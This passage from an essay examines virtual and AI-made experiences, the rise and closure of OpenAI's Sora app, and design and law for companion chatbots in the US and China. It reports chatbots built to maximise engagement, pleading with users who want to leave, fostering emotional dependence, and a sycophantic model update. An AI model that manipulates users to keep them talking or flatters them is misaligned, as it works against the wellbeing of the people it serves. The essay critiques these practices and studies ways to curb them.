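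Reviews also disagree about whether simulated nature improves positive mood. Li, Ding and colleagues (2023) pooled 26 publications in *Effects of immersion in a simulated natural environment on stress reduction* and found that it does, but positive mood fell in most of the simulations that Browning and colleagues examined. One of those six experiments suggests that the result depends on the comparison, as it does with chatbots. According to *A systematic literature review and meta‐analysis of virtual reality nature effects*, positive mood in that experiment rose among students who went outdoors, held steady among those who watched nature in a headset, and fell among those who did neither.

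The most careful recent comparison, *Effects of a Virtual Reality–Based Natural Environment Intervention on Attention and Mood* (Chou, Lin and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 120 people in Taipei, aged 73 on average, to sit for 20 minutes in a park, watch a film of that park in a headset, or sit in a nearby urban area. On a scale from 10 to 50, positive mood improved by 3.9 points more in the real park than in the urban area, and by 2.8 points more in the virtual park. The researchers didn't compare the two parks directly, and the difference between their effects is well within the margin of error. The virtual park also improved people's memory for strings of digits, while the real one made no significant difference.

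Everyone in that trial sat still, including the people in the real park. This made it a fair test of the view, but the trial left out exercise and the company of a friend and a dog. Experiments that match the real activity to its simulation in this way will tend to understate what the nurse would lose by staying on her sofa.

*Effects of Digital Nature Interventions on Positive Psychological Outcomes* (Poudel, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 67 publications, most of which reported favourable results. The review starts from a theory of well-being that includes relationships and accomplishment, but the studies mostly measured stress, anxiety, mood, how restorative the scene felt and how connected to nature people felt. Many had fewer than 100 participants. Follow-up was usually short, and a study that ends with the virtual session can't show whether owning a headset would keep people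 indoors.

### Outings for people who can't go out

The bedbound man can't climb the hill, so he has already lost most of what the film leaves out. A view could also be what someone needs during a painful medical procedure. The University of Vienna's *Nature exposure is associated with reduced self-reported pain* (2026) describes an analysis of 62 studies with 4,439 participants, mostly in acute pain. Exposure to nature, from pictures to VR, was associated with small to moderate reductions in reported pain.

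Early results with virtual travel were promising for care home residents. In *Virtual tourism for older adults living in residential care*, Fiocco, Millett and colleagues (2021) gave 18 residents virtual trips three times a week, and reported less anxiety and fatigue straight after a trip, and more social engagement and a better quality of life after six weeks. The study had no control group. In another study, *Virtual Reality Therapy for Depression and Mood in Long-Term Care Facilities*, 11 residents pedalled exercise machines in front of projected cycling footage. Most enjoyed it and reminisced about cycling, but the group's mood and apathy didn't change significantly.

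Giroux, Delphin-Combe and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Virtual Reality Immersion Process as a Nonpharmacological Intervention*, compared virtual trips with pen-and-paper activities that a care home might offer. The 56 participants lived in five French nursing homes and had symptoms such as agitation or apathy. Most had dementia. Half were to join group VR sessions twice a week for six weeks, where they saw Alaska under the Northern Lights, a goat farm and the sights of Lyon. The others did quizzes, crosswords and similar activities in groups.

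The VR group's symptom score fell from 27 to 23 out of 144 and the other group's from 29 to 27, which is not a significant difference. Both groups felt better after their sessions. The VR group tended to interact less with other people. This difference was significant only when the researchers adjusted for cognitive ability, which they could do for just 28 residents. Observers watched each person for only four minutes a session, so this is weak evidence, though a crossword does give people something to work on together.

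The films took up 7 to 12 minutes of each 45-minute session, and a staff member then led about 25 minutes of conversation about them. If the sessions helped residents, the conversation may have contributed as much as the films.

VR did better against ordinary hospital care. Appel, Appel and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Impact of Virtual Reality on the Behavioral and Psychological Symptoms*, studied 69 patients with dementia in a Toronto hospital, about half of whom watched calming 360-degree films every one to three days. Nurses recorded less aggression in the VR group, but the films had no clear effect on apathy, falls, length of stay or quality of life. With this many outcomes, one could easily improve by chance. The pandemic also stopped the trial well short of its target of 225 patients. A researcher chatted with all the patients before assessing them, but only the VR group also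 had the researcher's company during the films.

A home that offers its residents no afternoon activities might therefore do them some good by buying headsets, though running a quiz might do them as much good.

### From filmed woods to generated ones

Nearly all of these simulations were films of real places or ordinary computer graphics, so the results apply to AI-made experiences only by analogy. AI could make a virtual wood more useful to the bedbound man, for example by recreating the one he used to walk in. But a generated wood may not exist anywhere, whereas the people in Taipei watched a park they could have visited, and some viewers may care about that difference.

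Knowing or suspecting that AI made a video seems to change how people watch it. Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?*, tracked the eye movements of 40 people watching real and AI-generated videos. Where people looked depended more on whether they thought a video was real than on whether it was. The researchers suggest that merely being aware of AI video may turn passive viewing into a search for mistakes. If so, a generated forest might be less restful than a filmed one, even if the two looked equally good.

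Learning that AI made a video can also reduce trust in it. *PaperTok* (2026) tested AI-generated videos that explain scientific research and found this effect among 36% of ordinary viewers and 67% of researchers. People have less reason to mind when a video is only meant to amuse them. Some viewers also don't notice that a video is AI-made. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026) used 21 matched pairs of AI-generated and human-made videos and found that people who overestimated their ability to tell them apart were more inclined to share the videos.

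These studies concern attention, trust and sharing. Researchers could test whether generated scenery calms people by showing them the same forest scene under different labels, as Rubin and colleagues did with sympathetic messages.

### The rise and closure of Sora

OpenAI launched Sora, an app for making and watching short AI videos, on 30 September 2025. Users described a scene in text and could put themselves and their friends in it. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) acknowledged worries about addiction and isolation and said the company was "not optimizing for time spent in feed". By default, the app favoured videos from people users knew and videos likely to inspire them to make their own. OpenAI also said it would periodically ask users about their well-being.

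Altman set a more demanding test in *Sora 2*. Most users, looking back over six months, should feel that the app had made their lives better. If they didn't, OpenAI would change it, and would close it if the changes failed. This test comes much closer to measuring long-run interests than retention does, although users have to guess what their lives would have been like without Sora. Altman also wrote that if users "truly just want to doom scroll and be angry", OpenAI would help them do that.

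The Sora app at first topped Apple's App Store chart and reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*. Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) cites estimates that new downloads then fell by 32% between November and December, when most apps do well. OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close Sora, and the app shut on 26 April.

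OpenAI's stated reasons were a need to focus and growing demand for computing power. It said the research team would keep simulating the physical world to advance robotics. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the app reached about a million users, then fell to around 500,000 and never recovered, while costing about $1 million a day. OpenAI wanted the computing power for coding and business products, where it faced strong competition from Anthropic. It also had copyright problems and feared that low-quality videos would damage its brand.

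On those figures, each remaining user cost OpenAI about $2 a day, or $60 a month. Character.AI, which generated mostly text, spent about 50 cents per user per month on computing in 2025. The companies may count users differently, but the gap is so large that Sora could have failed financially even if its users had loved it. The closure is therefore stronger evidence about the price of generating video in early 2026 than about whether people want to watch it.

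Sora's loss of half its users is better evidence about demand. It suggests that much of the app's appeal was novelty, which also wore off for the warmer chatbots in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. But half a million people kept using Sora, and those who left may have tired of the app itself, or of a feed with only AI-made videos, and still enjoy such videos elsewhere.

Altman later told the journalist Laurie Segall that OpenAI closed Sora to avoid adding the addictive features that would have made it profitable (Çelebi, 2026, *Altman reveals why Sora is coming to an end*). That is a more flattering explanation than falling popularity. If it is true, OpenAI gave up engagement it could have had, and a company with fewer scruples or cheaper computing might find plenty of demand for a more habit-forming version.

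We can't tell from the closure whether Sora was good for its users either. OpenAI announced it six days before the first public users reached six months with the app, so nobody could yet have applied Altman's test in full. Whether it was good for them probably depended on how they used it. If the nurse and her friend spent an evening putting each other into absurd Viking films, Sora gave them something to do together, though it took less skill than filming one themselves. If she scrolled through strangers' clips until midnight, it replaced whatever she would otherwise have done, which might have been a walk or scrolling through TikTok.

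Meta's Vibes is a similar feed of AI-made videos. Dorn (2025), in *Doomscrolling on Vibes, Meta's new AI slop feed*, considers whether TikTok's model can work when nearly everyone involved is a bot. Vibes could eventually provide a better test of demand than Sora did, because Meta already makes money from advertisements in feeds and can afford to wait. Useful measures would be how many people still watch after several months and whether they are glad they did.

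## Whether design and law can make the products serve users

A chatbot company could hold its product to the six-month test that OpenAI set for Sora, but it would have to wait much longer for results than it does now, and it might find that the version that did best on the test kept people talking for less time. Laws could push companies to use such a test. American laws on AI companions mostly deal with suicide and children, while China's rules address emotional dependence at any age. The largest Chinese companies responded to those rules by removing characters that some people had talked to for years.

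### What the company would measure

Chai's app labelled a reply as good if the user wrote again. A company that cared about the long run would rather label a reply as good if the user was doing better six months later. But if the nurse gets ten replies a night, Chai's method would produce about 1,800 labels in those six months, while asking her at the end how her life is going would produce only one answer. That answer can't show which replies helped, or whether any did.

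The company would therefore have to compare whole versions of the chatbot, giving each to a random group of users and surveying them months later. The effects may be tiny. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the estimated effect of a warmer chatbot on social health was 0.04 SD. The company would need about 10,000 completed questionnaires per group to detect an effect that small, or 100,000 users per group if one in ten answers. It needs only 1,600 users per group to detect a change of 0.1 SD in the number of messages people send, which the app counts automatically.

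Time is a bigger obstacle. Slingshot improved its chatbot's retention over eight rounds of testing that took about 48 hours each. If each round needed a six-month follow-up, eight rounds would take four years, and the company would probably have replaced the underlying model several times by then.

The wording of the questions matters too. Replika users who found the app humanlike said it had helped their relationships, but a questionnaire that didn't mention Replika showed no such change. So the company should ask, without mentioning its product, how lonely people are and how often they see friends. It should also ask people who have stopped using the app, since they may have left because it made them miserable.

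A company could save time by looking for early signs that predict later answers. Perhaps users who mention seeing friends in their first month tend to be less lonely in their sixth. The company could then prefer versions whose users mention seeing friends more often. But a chatbot selected this way might ask about friends every evening, and users would mention friends whether or not they had seen any. So the company would have to keep checking the early sign against what people reported later.

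A company could also leave one user in a hundred on a plainer version of its app for a year. For an app with 20 million users, that is a comparison group of 200,000, more than enough to detect small differences. The test would cost fairly little, but the company's lawyers might dislike it, because if it showed that the main version makes people lonelier, the company could no longer say it didn't know.

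### How far the chatbot should act like a friend

Companies can make some design changes without waiting for such data. A company loses little by letting people leave when they say goodbye, since even the most effective attempt to keep users in the farewell experiments held them for only about eighty seconds more.

It is harder to decide how much a chatbot should act as if it had feelings. In *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI*, Neugnot-Cerioli (2026) treats this as something designers can adjust to reduce the risks to teenagers. Kirk and colleagues adjusted it with their steering vector. The colder versions were about as helpful as the warmer ones, and people grew less attached to them, which suggests that a company could make its chatbot colder with little loss to its users.

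However, De Freitas and colleagues found that a caring companion relieved loneliness about four times as much as an unemotional assistant, at least for the next few minutes. A designer might be able to keep most of that relief by having the chatbot pay close attention to the user's feelings without claiming any of its own. For example, it could tell the nurse "That sounds like a horrible shift" but not "I missed you today", which is probably false. Neither experiment tested attention and claimed feelings separately, so it is unclear how much each contributes to the comfort or the attachment.

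### Practice for human contact

The Stanford report on AI companions recommends a more ambitious change. According to Linthicum, it holds that companions should serve as practice for human connection and not as a replacement for it, though it gives no overall verdict on them. The report grew out of a November 2025 workshop attended by people from OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Character.AI, as well as academics and campaigners.

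Rehearsing a conversation helps only if the real one follows, so the chatbot might ask the nurse the next day whether she has talked to her manager. If a shy student has rehearsed the same lunch invitation for six weeks without inviting anyone, the chatbot has become a substitute for human contact, even if his rehearsals have improved.

The idea works less well for the bedbound man. If he has no friends or visitors, a companion that keeps urging him to call a friend will remind him of that every evening. A well-designed companion would need to know what alternatives its user has, and users may not want to tell it. Any user might also switch from a companion that nags to one that doesn't, so the first company to send its users elsewhere could lose them to a competitor. That is an argument for rules that bind every company.

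The report recommends that companies resist the incentive to maximise engagement and that they share data with academics, who need it for long-term studies and are more independent than a company's own researchers. It also recommends that policymakers set standards for liability and for checking users' ages. It favours age checks built into the phone or computer over separate checks by each app, but acknowledges that no trusted third party can yet do this on a large scale.

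The workshop's participants disagreed about how far companies should restrict erotic role play for adults, how much emotional intimacy a companion should foster with them, and where protecting them becomes paternalism. The disagreement is partly about a factual question, whether adults notice when a companion is bad for them. Someone who thinks they do will see a limit on intimacy as an insult, while someone who thinks the harm is too slow to notice will see it more as a precaution, like a seat belt. The disagreement is also about values, because an adult might know that a companion is making her lonelier and still prefer to keep it.

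### What OpenAI promises

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came to do, and that often "less time in the product is a sign it worked". It introduced pop-ups during long sessions that ask whether it's a good time for a break. It also said ChatGPT should help people think through whether to leave a boyfriend rather than tell them what to do.

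These aims are sensible and go directly against Chai's label. But OpenAI also said it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that they find ChatGPT useful. That is probably right for someone who wants help with lab results, but a nightly return could be a bad sign for the nurse. The company's final test was "if someone we love turned to ChatGPT for support, would we feel reassured?" This is a good question, but OpenAI's staff would be the ones answering it, and the users' own answers six months later would be better evidence.

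OpenAI argued that its goals align with its users' goals, because people whom ChatGPT helps will stay subscribed. But a habit-forming chatbot would also keep its subscribers, and the argument is even weaker for a chatbot funded by advertising. Rijo describes a new industry that places advertisements in chatbot conversations, including a firm that raised $10 million for this in April 2025.

Outsiders can test how a chatbot talks, but they can't easily see what its maker counts as success. OpenAI quickly withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update, which is some evidence that the company means what it says about its goals. Kirk and colleagues found that newer models tended to be more relationship-seeking, which is less encouraging about the industry as a whole. But a company could make its chatbot warmer without aiming for longer conversations, so the finding doesn't show that any company broke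 a promise.

### What American laws require

California passed the best-known American law on companion chatbots in October 2025. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as one "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and sustaining a relationship across conversations, a definition that seems broad enough to include ChatGPT. Operators must tell people that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and they must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user to take a break at least every three hours. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 for each one.

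An earlier draft would have gone much further. The July version, described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243* (2025), required operators to take reasonable steps to stop companions encouraging "increased engagement, usage, or response rates". It would also have stopped companions giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do. Independent auditors would have checked compliance, and operators would have published a summary of the results. By October, the California Legislature had removed all of these requirements and replaced the clause on engagement with the duty to tell people that a chatbot isn't human.

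Read literally, the dropped clause might have banned ordinary conversation. A companion that asks "What did your manager say?" encourages a response, as almost any good listener does. A narrower ban on obstructing people who want to leave would have been easier to defend.

On the day he signed SB 243, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill on children's use of companions. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that he thought the bill might amount to banning children from using conversational bots, and that he promised to work on the issue again in 2026. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that Newsom signed the resulting bill, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. It limits how long minors can use chatbots and requires operators to alert parents if they detect a threat of self-harm. OpenAI supported it. Another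 law signed that day requires social media companies either to remove "addictive" tools such as autoplay for under-16s or to bar under-16s entirely. This second law is the closest American counterpart to a limit on moreishness in the Kleinberg model, but it doesn't apply to companions.

New York's law has been in force since 5 November 2025. It covers systems that remember users across sessions, ask unprompted questions about their emotions and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. If a system has to do all three to be covered, a company could avoid the law by stopping its chatbot from asking the unprompted questions. That might not be a bad outcome, but it would remove the law's protections for users in crisis.

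| Law | Date | What it requires | Limits on engagement itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Signed October 2025 | Disclosure that the chatbot is AI; suicide protocol | Break reminders every three hours, for known minors |
| New York, Article 47 | In force November 2025 | Disclosure; referral to crisis services | None comparable |
| California, SB 1119 | Signed September 2026 | Safety plans; alerts to parents | Time limits, for minors |
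| Oregon, SB 1546, and Washington, HB 2225 | In force January 2027 | Measures against suicide, self-harm and sexual exploitation | Bans on reward loops and pretended abandonment, for minors |
| China, Interim Measures | In force July 2026 | Disclosure; crisis intervention; no virtual partners for minors | Reminders every two hours; no obstructing exit; no inducing dependence, at any age |

Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* notes that no American law protects adults from products designed to make them dependent. A federal bill, the GUARD Act, would restrict emotionally manipulative design and keep minors off AI companions. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they assess the safety of companions. By August 2026 its inquiry had led to no rule,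 settlement or enforcement action.

### Whether reminders are likely to help

Few people will see the break reminders these laws require, which come every two or three hours. Character.AI's users spent an average of 80 minutes a day on the app, too little to trigger a reminder even in one sitting. The heaviest user in the OpenAI and MIT trial averaged 28 minutes a day. Reminders might still help the small group who talk for many hours at a time, who are also the most worrying users, but people can dismiss a pop-up in a second.

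Disclosure can change how people respond to a chatbot, as it did in the experiments by Rubin and colleagues. But those participants learned something from the label, whereas a woman who has talked to the same character for two years already knows it is an AI. Disclosure therefore corrects false beliefs much better than it addresses attachment.

Time limits are harder to ignore, but only if the company knows which users are children. China requires people to register for many apps with an ID or phone number, but Just Security reports that minors get around this by using an adult's.

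### China's rule against inducing dependence

China's measures apply to services that imitate a person's character and keep up an emotional interaction with the user. City-Yuwa, a Japanese law firm, translated them in full in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Article 8 forbids companies from pandering to users so much that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer. Article 10 forbids companies from making it a goal of the service to replace social contact. Article 19 requires the service to stop promptly when a user asks to leave and forbids it from continuing the conversation to keep her there, which would seem to make a reply such as "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" illegal.

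Xin (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, compares a draft of these measures with the laws of California and New York. She finds that the American laws let users decide what relationship they want with an AI and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide, while the Chinese rules treat users as vulnerable and protect their real social ties. The American approach resembles Zuckerberg's principle that people know what is valuable in their lives. The Chinese approach is closer to an objective list theory, since it protects human relationships whether or not a user wants them. Yet Article 6 encourages companionship services for elderly people, so the measures also accommodate people like the bedbound man.

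Article 10 will be difficult to enforce because it depends on a company's intent. A company that trains its chatbot to get replies can say it is trying to entertain. Services with at least a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users must submit safety assessments that cover how long people use the service, but the assessments don't have to measure dependence separately. The fines are also small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), even when someone's life or health has been harmed. The authorities can also shut down a service, which is a much stronger threat.

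Chen Liang, a law school dean quoted in Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026), expects the measures to move companies away from maximising engagement. But the first visible result was that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent all removed custom characters from their main AI apps by the deadline and kept the general assistants, even though the measures don't ban companions for adults. ByteDance sent users of its Doubao app to Maoxiang, another of its apps, which is built entirely around talking to characters.

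A nurse in Shanghai could therefore still tell Doubao about her bad shift. Any rule that targets companions as a type of product has this weakness. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) concludes that separating "AI companions" from other chatbots isn't meaningful for policy.

### What users lose when a companion disappears

Li Linlin, 24, had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years. She cried for days after losing him and said it felt as if their parents had forced them apart (Fu, 2026, *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations*). Another user compared the announcement to "being told the date of my lover's death" (The Star, 2026, *Beijing edict leaves Chinese with virtual lovers heartbroken*). Some people lost characters they had modelled on dead relatives. Some parents were relieved,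 because they had worried about how much their small children used companions.

Nobody knows how many people were affected. The Next Web reports that Doubao had 382 million monthly users in May 2026, but ByteDance hasn't published how many had a companion. The press accounts come from people upset enough to talk to a journalist. AIBM (2025), an American institute that studies boys and men, cites a 2024 study by Banks that documented withdrawal-like symptoms when earlier services shut down.

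Grief at losing a companion is a real harm, and it comes immediately, whereas any benefit from more human contact would take months to appear. The grief doesn't show that the companion was good for someone, since people also grieve for relationships that were bad for them. Zhao and colleagues found that people became slightly less lonely after two weeks without AI, but their participants had volunteered, mostly used AI for work and knew they would get it back. None of this was true of Li Linlin. Researchers could learn a lot by comparing people who lost a character in July with similar users of smaller apps that kept running, provided that not too many of the first group had moved to those apps.

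Companies also end these relationships when no law requires it. Yang, in *‘Cyber heartbreak’ wave sweeps China social media*, describes users mourning AI partners that turned cold after an update or vanished when a server closed. A company can also go bankrupt, although Character.AI's users are likely to keep their characters.

Governments could make these losses less painful. China's measures require companies to give notice before closing a service, but don't say how much. Users of Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen got about ten days. Doubao users had three months to save what was left, while Alibaba told Qwen users they would lose their settings and past conversations at shutdown. One person interviewed by Sixth Tone wants platforms to let users save memories and move characters elsewhere, and to give them a chance to mourn.

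Moving a character to another app would spare its user from losing it but also preserve any dependence on it. A gentler rule might stop companies from offering the most habit-forming characters to new users while letting existing users keep theirs, perhaps without the pleading and other features designed to keep people using them. Even that could upset people, as Replika's changes did in 2023. Rules about attachment would hurt fewer people if introduced sooner, because more people become attached each year.
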